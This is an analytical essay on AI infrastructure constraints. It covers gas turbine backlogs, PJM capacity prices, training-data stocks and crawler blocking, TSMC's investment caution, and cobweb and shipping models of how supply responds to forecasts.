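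The third quarter's 11 gigawatts was the smallest amount since the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie predicted in April that turbine orders would peak in 2026, while Strazik expected total contracts to keep growing through 2027. Both could be right, because the total grows whenever the company signs more than it ships. The weak quarter may also mean only that buyers are reluctant to commit to a turbine five years away.

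### How fast turbine factories can expand

Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts in August. It had booked 15 gigawatts in the latest quarter and shipped 6. At that shipping rate, or 24 gigawatts a year, the backlog would take 2.9 years to clear, which is close to the company's quoted lead time of three years or more. Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order and planned to double its manufacturing capacity, Penrod reported in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. The companies may define a backlog differently, so adding their figures wouldn't give a reliable total.

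Quoted waits vary widely. In April, Wood Mackenzie put the wait at six years. In September, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reported that new orders would be delivered in 2032. Siemens Energy's shorter figure may apply to particular models, or to customers who already hold a slot.

GE Vernova is expanding inside its existing factories. It installed more than 200 new machines in 2025 and planned another 200 in 2026, and it began hiring and training workers a year before it needed them. For the 2028 increase, it is waiting for castings and forgings, the rough metal parts it makes into turbines. These should arrive in 2027. Wood Mackenzie names single-crystal blades as a key bottleneck. Manufacturers grow each blade as one metal crystal so it can withstand the heat in the hottest part of the turbine, and few workers have the skills to do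 this.

An analyst asked GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, whether the company was still ruling out major new capacity. He described plans to raise output from existing buildings, and later said that supply and demand looked balanced over the next five to six years. GE Vernova has an interest in keeping supply tight, and the industry also remembers the glut that followed the turbine boom around 2000. The company has some protection against another glut because it will need part of the new capacity in the mid-2030s to service turbines it is selling now.

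Italy's Ansaldo is returning to the American gas turbine market (Sonal Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026), and ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American turbine orders. New suppliers make total output harder to predict from the plans of the three largest companies, although they need many of the same specialised parts.

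Prices rose much sooner. GE Vernova's turbine orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those of the previous quarter, and ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for the year to be nearly 50% above 2025. Part of the rise comes from a shift toward smaller turbines, which cost more per kilowatt. Wood Mackenzie's forecast of $600 per kilowatt would be almost three times the 2019 price.

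### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM, the largest American grid operator, provides a clearer example of a forecast that raised prices long before it could add supply. It runs auctions for capacity, which is a promise to be available when the grid needs power most. Owners of power plants and batteries can sell this promise, as can customers who agree to use less electricity. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. All accepted sellers in an area normally receive the same price, on top of what they earn from any electricity they sell.

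PJM decides how much capacity it needs by forecasting peak demand and adding a safety margin. Utilities tell PJM which large data centres they expect, and it includes many of these in the forecast. A data centre can therefore raise the price of capacity before it draws any power, even if its developer later abandons it.

PJM's capacity price was $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $270 for the following year. The next two auctions, in July and December 2025, ended at $329 and $333, the highest prices the rules allowed. PJM's forecast of peak demand was about 5.2 gigawatts higher for the December auction than for the July one, and data centres accounted for nearly all of the increase. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres were responsible for $23 billion, about half, of the total cost of the three auctions from July 2024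 to December 2025.

PJM's capacity price rose more than elevenfold in three auctions, but little new capacity followed. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied about 2.7 gigawatts in the July 2025 auction and 0.8 in December, while PJM bought about 134 gigawatts each time. The December auction left PJM 6.6 gigawatts short of its target.

Data centres caused only part of the rise. Before the July 2024 auction, PJM had also started to count gas plants as less reliable, after many failed in winter storms, and some old plants were closing. PJM normally holds these auctions three years ahead, but delays had cut the gap to between 11 and 18 months, which is too short to build a large gas plant. The price cap also weakened the incentive to add capacity. The auctions are therefore little guide to how much capacity high prices might bring by 2030, but they do show how small the response is over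 a year or so.

### Faster sources of power

Aeroderivatives are the most direct substitute for large turbines. GE Vernova makes models that produce 30 to 60 megawatts each. In the second quarter of 2026, it took orders for 61 of them, totaling roughly 2 to 4 gigawatts, but shipped only 16. That was about as many orders as in all of 2025. If orders keep coming in almost four times as fast as shipments go out, aeroderivatives will soon have a long queue too. The company is also adding 2 gigawatts of capacity at a French factory for an older turbine design that produces 60 to 100 megawatts.

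Other companies rebuild used engines. EconoTimes reports that PROENERGY will supply the data centre developer Crusoe with 13 generator sets, 650 megawatts in total, by summer 2027. Each contains an overhauled engine core of a type once used in airliners. Developers are also buying used power-plant turbines, and the head of the service company EthosEnergy called that market "very, very hot". Supply depends on how many old engines and turbines owners will sell, and moving a turbine from a working plant does not increase the world's generating capacity.

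Gas-burning piston engines produce a few megawatts each, so a large site needs hundreds. In October 2025, VoltaGrid announced that it would supply Oracle with 2.3 gigawatts from such engines. Strazik says some customers start early with small units and plan to keep them as backup, in place of the usual diesel generators, once their large turbines are running.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, which causes much less air pollution than burning it. Oracle chose them for its New Mexico campus for this reason. In 2025, Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, planned to have the capacity to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. GE Vernova is developing its own, but it was still testing how long they last and did not expect to discuss sales before 2027.

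A packaged boiler, which arrives largely assembled, can burn gas to make steam for a steam turbine, so the plant needs no gas turbine. Such a plant wastes more fuel than a combined-cycle plant. In November 2025, Babcock & Wilcox agreed to build four 300-megawatt units of this kind for the data centre company Applied Digital, with operation planned for 2028. That is a wait of over two years, which is longer than for an aeroderivative turbine but much shorter than for a new large gas turbine.

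The government can also keep old plants open. In May 2025, just before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania were due to close, the US Department of Energy ordered them to stay available. Together they can produce about 2.2 gigawatts. Such an order takes effect within days, faster than manufacturers can supply new equipment, but it only prevents a loss of capacity, and old plants break down more often.

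Batteries can keep a data centre running when the grid curtails its supply, so its owner can more easily accept the terms of a faster grid connection. They also smooth the sudden swings in power use that AI training causes, which are hard for generators on an isolated site to match.

These sources are large enough to matter in 2026, when Amodei expected the whole industry to add 10 to 15 gigawatts. At the second quarter's pace, GE Vernova would ship 2 to 4 gigawatts of aeroderivatives a year, and Bloom's planned output would add another 2. With piston engines and refurbished turbines, the total could plausibly reach 5 to 10 gigawatts a year worldwide. The data centre capacity this supports would be smaller, because some of the equipment would go to other customers and sites without a grid connection need spare generators.

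### Does power limit AI growth?

Some people in the industry think power is the limit that will hold AI back for years. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his biggest problem was now a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, rather than a shortage of chips, and that chips could go unused as a result. The turbine market has tightened since then. GE Vernova expected that by the end of 2026 it would be mostly sold out through 2030, and Siemens Energy told analysts in November that high demand could last until 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

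Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued the opposite in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They think AI companies will probably find enough power, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips and the companies can pay for sources that other buyers find too expensive.

Wood Mackenzie estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant. At the 2026 turbine price of $600 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt plant would cost $2–3 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the chips it powers. Doubling the cost of the plant would raise the combined cost of plant and chips by only 4 to 6%. If the chips stay useful for five years, each year without power wastes about $10 billion of their value. A developer who could get power a year sooner by building a temporary plant before the permanent one would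 save money even after paying for both.

But paying more does not create more turbine blades, so when one company outbids another for a turbine, the total stays the same, as it does with existing chips. AI companies have other buyers to outbid, since data centres account for only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracts. But many of the remaining customers are utilities, and some of them want turbines to supply data centres. The argument therefore depends on how quickly makers can expand production of the alternatives. Strazik said he could see the industry's capacity for large turbines six years ahead, but found it harder to know how much the makers of much smaller units could produce. Higher prices are more likely to increase the supply of these smaller units.

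Money does not remove every legal obstacle either. According to ServerNews, SpaceXAI could be fined $6.1 million over the construction of a data centre in Mississippi and faces new litigation over gas turbines. A court order to switch off turbines would matter more than the fine, which is tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

If power were the main limit, unused chips would pile up while rents for running chips stayed high. If chips were the limit, some data centres would have power but too few chips to use it. Nadella's remark fits the first pattern, at least for Microsoft in late 2025. For most of 2026, though, Chiam and colleagues and other analysts saw wafers and memory as the main limits on computing power, and chip output kept growing at its earlier pace. Rents were falling in the part of the market where The Information reported unsold servers in November, which suggests weaker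 demand rather than a power shortage.

So far the evidence favours Epoch AI's position for the industry as a whole, although power has delayed individual sites by months or years. Its argument is weaker at the scale Amodei expects later. He spoke of about 100 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in 2028, but Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of gas turbines a year. Even if AI companies bought every turbine, they would need solar power, the existing grid or some other source for the rest. Chips could also fall short. Dylan Patel estimates that 100 gigawatts would require about two-thirds of the EUV machines likely to exist by then. If demand grows as Amodei expects, power and chips could both start to limit construction at around the same time.

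## Stocks of training data

Developers have trained language models mostly on text that people wrote and put on the web. That text grows by a few percent a year, but a forecast that it will run out is easier to influence than a forecast of turbine deliveries. Developers can train only on text that they can lawfully and technically obtain, and models learn far more from some of it than from the rest. Both the text developers can obtain and the amount a model learns from it can change within months.

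### How much text exists

Researchers measure text in tokens, the fragments that models read. In English a token averages about 0.8 words, so a 100,000-word book has about 125,000 tokens.

The best-known forecast of a shortage comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper that they revised in 2024. The revised paper estimates how much text there is on the indexed web, the pages that search engines list:

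tokens in year y = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

One estimate starts from 250 billion pages in Google's index, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens in 2024. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the central estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The stock grows by between 0 and 10% a year.

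Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from experiments with filtered web pages that developers could use 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Training on the same text several times has an effect similar to having up to five times as much. Using middle values, 20% of the 510 trillion tokens multiplied by three gives 306 trillion. In a summary of the revised *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give an effective stock of about 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

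A forecast can hardly increase the amount of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If all of it were good enough to train on three times, it would almost double the effective stock. But training datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, so a year of this work would delay a shortage by only about nine months.

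### The predicted dates

The largest training datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues also worked from forecasts of computing power. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Earlier research had found that a given amount of computing produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations and D the number of tokens, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6). A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens.

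They gave the two methods equal weight. If trends continued, models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), most likely in 2028. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Doing this moderately would move the date up to 2027, and doing it to an extreme would move it up to 2025.

The original 2022 paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The forecast of demand was about right, but the estimate of the stock was far too low. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and scientific papers, and this finding raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of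 two to five.

In December 2026 the predicted period has only just begun. If the old trend had continued, the largest datasets would now have roughly 90 to 130 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range for the stock but well below the central estimate. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers of leading models often don't publish their dataset sizes. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that Elon Musk has already called human training data "exhausted", and disputes this claim. Research from this year still treats the shortage as a future event. The 2028 date remains plausible for public text, but it is a weaker guide to AI progress than it seemed in 2024, because developers have found other ways to train models.

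### What developers can obtain

Most websites have a file called robots.txt that sets out where crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may go. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used monthly archive copies to track these files from 2016 to April 2024 at 14,000 sites whose text appears in three widely used training collections. They counted a site's text as restricted if its file completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler.

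The restricted share of all text rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group. Longpre and colleagues expected another 2 to 4% of all text to become restricted by April 2025. Many sites had stricter terms of service, which covered about half of all text, though most crawlers ignore them.

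The sharp rise began right after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could block. Owners therefore seem to have been reacting to AI companies' use of their work and to a new way of refusing it, rather than to any forecast about the stock of text.

The share of sites that block AI crawlers depends heavily on what they publish. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about three-quarters of 30 large newspaper sites had blocked them, starting in mid-2023. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers by a news standards body, found that 38% block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and that half block no AI crawler. Startups mostly want people to find them, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of 569 startup sites blocked any training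 crawler in October 2026.

Some publishers that had blocked AI crawlers lifted their blocks in 2024. Zhao and Berman compared newspapers that had blocked the crawlers with those that had not yet done so or never did, and estimated that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Other publishers make exceptions for developers that pay. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes news sites that barred the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had a licence.

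In 2026, more websites blocked AI training crawlers, and more explicitly allowed them. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that, in a sample of about 4,000 popular sites, the share that completely barred GPTBot rose from 8.1% in January to 12.2% in August, while the number that explicitly allowed it more than doubled. The share that barred it fell back to 8.1% in September, which TechnologyChecker attributes to a change in the sample, since the figures for every training crawler fell in the same week.

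Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, changed its rules that same week. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from 15 September the company would block training crawlers from pages with advertising unless the owner chose otherwise. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let owners refuse training and still appear in search results. One company's decision can therefore change what developers may collect from many sites at once.

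AI bots can ignore a website's robots.txt file. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of their requests did so in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge these bots, so it benefits from concern about them. According to TechnologyChecker, websites themselves also refused 13.5% of AI bots' requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

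When websites start blocking AI crawlers, they mostly keep developers from getting new text. A block does not delete copies that developers already hold, and the non-profit Common Crawl has archived over 250 billion pages since 2008. Blocks can still change the mix of text that developers collect next. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers much more.

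Developers are looking for text elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good sources and sometimes paying for them. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 ruling in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The judge held that this was lawful, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Scanning adds good text, but not much of it. Ten million books of 100,000 words each would contain about 1.25 trillion tokens, less than half a percent of the effective stock.

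Social media and private messages hold far more data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubt developers could do so, because of privacy law and because rival companies control the data. Governments can also open up new sources. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

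### Getting more from the same text

Researchers can change how much a model learns from a given text faster than people can write more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. Repeating the text or enlarging the model improved results at first, then made them worse because the model began to memorise its training text. They then used a penalty against large parameter values (weight decay) up to 30 times stronger than usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of the two changes together.

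Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started from models that already had the stronger penalty. They trained each model on both the normal text and a copy with random words hidden. This improved predictions at all five model sizes, about as much as training on 1.3 times the text would have. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which matters because developers keep making models larger.

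Changing the stock of training data moves the date of a shortage by less than one might expect. The shifts below assume that datasets would otherwise keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Change | Stock multiplied by | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers obey the robots.txt blocks of April 2024 | 0.93–0.95 | About 1 month earlier |
| Developers also obey terms of service | 0.45–0.55 | 8–11 months earlier |
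| Filtering web pages better | 5 | 22 months later |
| Repeating text | 2–5 | 10–22 months later |
| The combined method of Kim and colleagues | 5.17 | 23 months later |
| Hiding random words, as Xu and colleagues did | 1.3 | 4 months later |

The 2028 date already accounts for filtering and repetition. The last two rows are much less certain because both experiments used less than a millionth of the text that leading models may soon need. Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist with more text, but they are extrapolating from small models.

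Developers can also have models write new training text in large quantities. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But models can get worse when trained on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. After several rounds the output was repetitive nonsense, a failure they called "model collapse". Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that errors stopped building up if each round added generated text to the human text instead of replacing it.

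Generated text makes better training data when it stays close to a human source. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as Wikipedia's, and trained new models on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The new models reached the same performance about three times faster than models trained on the originals alone.

Computers can also check the answers to some tasks, so developers need far fewer human examples for them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, this way on mathematics and programming problems, with no human-written solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But DeepSeek had already trained the underlying model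 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so reinforcement learning supplemented the text rather than replacing it. The method is also harder to apply to essays or business advice, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Was the forecast self-defeating?

The 2022 forecast's date was wrong mostly because the forecast underestimated how useful ordinary web pages were. The forecast would be self-defeating only if people's reactions to it had caused the error. It may have contributed to one of the corrections, though. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues cited the predicted shortage as a reason for their 2023 experiments, which showed how far developers could repeat text.

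The 2024 version is harder to judge because it describes only what happens if trends continue. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on substitutes to rise as text became scarce, and those efforts to succeed. If that happens, their wider forecast will have been self-consistent, even if models never train on the whole stock.

Academic research on scarce data shows the clearest signs of the forecast's influence. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both cite it to explain why their question matters, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) lists it as a reference. But citations are weak evidence of influence, since researchers may use a well-known forecast to justify work they already wanted to do.

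Reinforcement learning would almost certainly have spread anyway. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself in 2017, and developers would want models that solve mathematics problems even if text were plentiful. Demand for data has also grown in fields such as robotics, where web text was never the main source. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes Mecka AI, which records people making coffee or repairing machines so that robots can learn the movements, and which investors valued at $500 million after two years. Large developers could foresee a shortage without Epoch AI's help because they knew how much text they had and how quickly they were using it.

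The change in the predicted date from 2024 to 2028 offers one way to separate the two explanations. If developers were reacting to the forecast, the later date should have slowed their spending on substitutes after June 2024. If they were reacting to their own shortage, spending should have kept rising, and developers with little private text should have spent more than Google or Meta. Internal budgets and planning documents could settle this, but companies rarely publish them. The growth of data suppliers fits the shortage explanation. According to 姚, Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, tripled its valuation to over $3.5 billion within a year. On the evidence so far, the forecast was at most slightly self-defeating. It probably hastened some academic work, while the most important substitutes had other causes.

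### How text differs from a factory's output

Any number of developers can train on the same web page, but a chip can do only one company's work at a time. A better training method can also spread as soon as someone publishes it. Kim and colleagues released their code, so another team could try their method within days, while a company that wants more turbines has to wait for a manufacturer to build them.

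A shortage of text also slows progress gradually, because a developer with a fixed amount of text can still improve its models by making them larger, whereas a data centre without electricity produces nothing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models could provide gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power before progress levelled off. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Kim and colleagues cite, those gains would last over three years, so a shortage in 2028 might not stop progress from larger models until 2031.

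Nearly all of these substitutes need more computing power. Averaging several models means training each of them, hiding words means processing the text twice, and reinforcement learning means attempting the same problems many times. A forecast that text will run out could therefore lead developers to want more chips, but chipmakers could raise deliveries by only a few percent within six months.

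## How long investment takes to loosen the limits

The number of AI chips TSMC could make in 2026 depended heavily on its forecasts in 2023 and 2024. It invested about $30 billion in each of those years, according to figures in *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, when it invested $41 billion. A quantity such as chip output can therefore be insensitive to this year's forecasts and still depend on forecasts made three years ago.

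On the same call, in January 2026, an analyst asked whether that year's higher spending would balance supply and demand in 2027. Wei replied that the money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He was looking to 2028 and 2029 for more supply. Until then, TSMC would concentrate on getting more out of its existing factories.

Economists call this delay "time to build". Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, made it a central part of a model of the whole American economy, in which new productive capital takes several quarters to finish. A simple version for a single industry is:

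capacity in year t = (1 − d) × capacity in year t − 1 + projects started in year t − L

Here d is the share of capacity that wears out or closes each year, and L is the lead time in years. If L is 3, projects started in 2026 first add capacity in 2029. Companies have already started every project that will open in 2027 or 2028, so a new forecast can only lead them to speed up, delay or stop those projects.

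Prescott and Kydland found that their model fitted post-war American data surprisingly well. But *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) tested a very similar model and found that it left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained. A forecaster who knows the lead time can tell when new investment can take effect, but not how much companies will invest.

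### Why suppliers act on only part of a forecast

Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on such a scale would be a disaster for TSMC. A company that builds a chip factory or a turbine plant and then loses its customers can't get most of the money back. That makes it worth waiting for more evidence, even if the supplier thinks demand will probably last.

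Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion over its life if demand stays strong, or $5 billion if demand collapses. The supplier puts the chance of strong demand at 60%, so the factory would earn $20 billion on average and just cover its cost. If the supplier waits a year before deciding, it loses $3 billion of sales, which cuts its profit under strong demand from $10 billion to $7 billion, but it can avoid building if demand collapses. Waiting is therefore worth 60% of $7 billion, or $4.2 billion, so the supplier waits.

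With these numbers, building at once is better only if the chance of strong demand is above 83%. A bullish forecast that raised the supplier's confidence from 60% to 80% would have no effect on construction that year, while one that raised it to 85% would lead to a new factory. Lead times raise this threshold. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (2015) studied the 2000–2013 market for Capesize ships, which carry bulk cargo such as iron ore, and found that construction delays raise the level the market has to reach before investors should order a new ship.

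Suppliers also have reason to doubt the orders they receive. In a shortage, a customer that needs 10 chips and expects to get only half of what it asks for may order 20. If every customer does this, orders total twice what customers need, and the extra orders vanish as soon as supply improves. The network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after stocking up to meet inflated orders.

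Total orders can exceed demand even if no customer exaggerates. In July 2026 Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", according to TSMC's transcript. Suppose three chip designers each expect to win half of a 20-gigawatt market. Each orders 10 gigawatts in good faith, so TSMC receives orders for 30. It knows the total is 10 gigawatts too high, but not whose order to cut. If all three designers read the same bullish forecast, their orders are also much weaker evidence of demand than three independent judgements would be.

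TSMC therefore checks what its customers tell it. By January, Wei had asked all the large cloud companies how AI was helping their businesses, and had looked at their finances and at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. In July he said TSMC was tracking data centres' progress so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, according to the transcript from 张, and the results were reassuring. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's estimate of demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for power and customers' finances.

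Visiting sites makes TSMC less dependent on its customers' assurances. In January, cloud companies had told Wei that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. They wanted TSMC to expand, so they had a reason to play down other problems. Two months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive had said that power was a bigger problem for him than chips. But a site visit can only show whether customers are acting on their beliefs. If the cloud companies all trust the same over-optimistic forecast, TSMC's teams will still see many data centres under construction.

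Customers can get a supplier to build sooner by agreeing to bear part of the loss. In the factory example, the supplier would do better to build at once if customers guaranteed it more than $10.5 billion in case demand collapsed, even if it still saw only a 60% chance of strong demand. Deposits on turbines, chip orders that customers can't cancel and long data centre leases all work this way. Customers can lose money on these commitments. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need.

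These contracts make forecasts more effective, because they let a buyer who believes a forecast pay a sceptical supplier to act on it. They don't reduce the total risk, because if an AI company can't pay for the computing power it has reserved, the loss passes to the cloud provider or its lenders.

### The cobweb model

When suppliers respond too strongly to high prices, their new capacity can arrive all at once and cause a glut. The cobweb model, which economists first used for farm goods, is the simplest account of this.

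Suppose that suppliers make 20 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year, and that a chip rents for $3 an hour. A jump in demand then raises the rent to $4.80. Each extra gigawatt of yearly output would lower the rent by 20 cents. Suppliers assume that today's rent will last, and they plan 4 gigawatts of yearly output beyond the original 20 for every dollar the rent is above $3. New plans take two years to carry out.

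| Year | Output | Rent per hour | Output planned for two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 GW | $4.80 | 27.2 GW |
| 2 | 27.2 GW | $3.36 | 21.4 GW |
| 4 | 21.4 GW | $4.51 | 26.0 GW |
| 6 | 26.0 GW | $3.59 | 22.4 GW |

The market slowly settles at 24 gigawatts and a rent of $4. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because suppliers add 4 gigawatts for every extra dollar of rent, which then lowers the rent by 80 cents. If they added 6 gigawatts per dollar, each swing would be 20% larger than the last.

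A good forecast could prevent the glut. If a trusted forecaster predicted a rent of $4 and suppliers planned on that basis, they would make 24 gigawatts and the rent would be $4, so the forecast would be self-consistent. Caution would also help, since suppliers who planned only 2 gigawatts for every dollar would make 23.6 gigawatts in year 2, close to the same 24. TSMC's scepticism may therefore protect the industry from a glut, although it prolongs the shortage if demand keeps growing.

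A farmer can plant less next year, but a chip factory lasts for decades and is worth running as long as its sales cover its running costs, so a glut of chips would last longer than the model suggests. Fast growth in demand would shorten it. In year 2 of the example, output is 13% above the level at which the market would settle. If demand grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent pace for computing capacity, it would absorb that surplus in about seven weeks. A serious glut would probably require demand growth to slow sharply while two or three years' worth of earlier orders were still arriving.

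### Evidence from shipping

Economists have studied these delays in shipping, where a new vessel takes 18 months or more to arrive, depending on how busy the shipyards are, according to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*. In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, Kalouptsidi (2014) used second-hand ship prices to work out how much owners thought a ship was worth. She then compared three versions of the industry: one where waiting times lengthened when many owners were ordering, as they do in reality, one where waiting times stayed constant, and one where ships arrived immediately. Prices fell as she removed the delays, while investment became higher and more volatile.

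Building delays therefore raised prices but also made investment steadier. The second result fits poorly with the cobweb model, in which the delay causes the swings. The likely explanation is that a shipowner who has to wait two or three years for a ship knows that today's high freight rates may be gone by then, and so orders less.

Shipowners don't look ahead perfectly, though. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for second-hand vessels and ordered many new ones, and then earned poor returns. To explain this, Greenwood and Hanson needed a model in which owners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook how much their competitors are investing.

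Cloud companies and data centre developers resemble these shipowners more than TSMC does. Each knows its own plans much better than those of its rivals, which are responding to the same demand. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it knows most of the industry's plans for new supply. But it can still misjudge how long the boom will last. Wei said in January that he did not know whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row.

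A widely believed forecast can lengthen its own response horizon by adding to equipment queues in a boom. If a bullish forecast persuades a hundred utilities, rather than just one, to order turbines, the queue grows and later buyers wait longer.

### Two earlier cycles

The American gas turbine boom around 2000 followed the cobweb pattern fairly closely. In June 1998, wholesale electricity prices in the Midwest briefly passed $7,000 per megawatt-hour, more than a hundred times their usual level. California ran short of power in 2000 and 2001. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, independent developers ordered many turbines. According to the US Energy Information Administration, developers added a record 58 gigawatts of power plants in 2002, including 57 gigawatts that burned gas.

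By then the high prices had gone. According to the same agency, the combined-cycle gas plants operating in 2005 produced only about 35% of what they could have at full power. Several developers went bankrupt, including Mirant in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. Overbuilding was only one cause. The price of natural gas roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2005, which made the new plants expensive to run, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 made lenders wary of the whole industry.

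The boom is also a reason not to treat turbine supply as fixed for long. Four years after the first price spike, the United States alone added 57 gigawatts of gas plants in a year, close to the 60 to 70 gigawatts of gas turbines that Wood Mackenzie thinks the whole world can now make a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the earlier boom, because about a third of a combined-cycle plant's output comes from its steam turbine. Manufacturers expanded that quickly in the late 1990s, but they are more cautious now.

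Memory chips went through a faster cycle after the pandemic. People working from home bought computers, memory makers expanded, and their customers built up stocks of chips. In 2022 sales of phones and PCs fell, and customers used up their stocks instead of buying more. Revenue at Micron, an American memory maker, fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when the company lost $5.8 billion. Micron cut its yearly investment from about $12 billion to under $8 billion. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and cut its investment by more than half.

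The 2023 cuts partly caused the memory shortage of 2026, since the factories that Micron and SK Hynix postponed could have been running by then. But AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory would have strained supply anyway. In both industries, a change in investment took about two to four years to show up clearly in supply.

### How soon each kind of response arrives

Some responses to a forecast need only a new contract, while others need a new power line. The times in this table are approximate.

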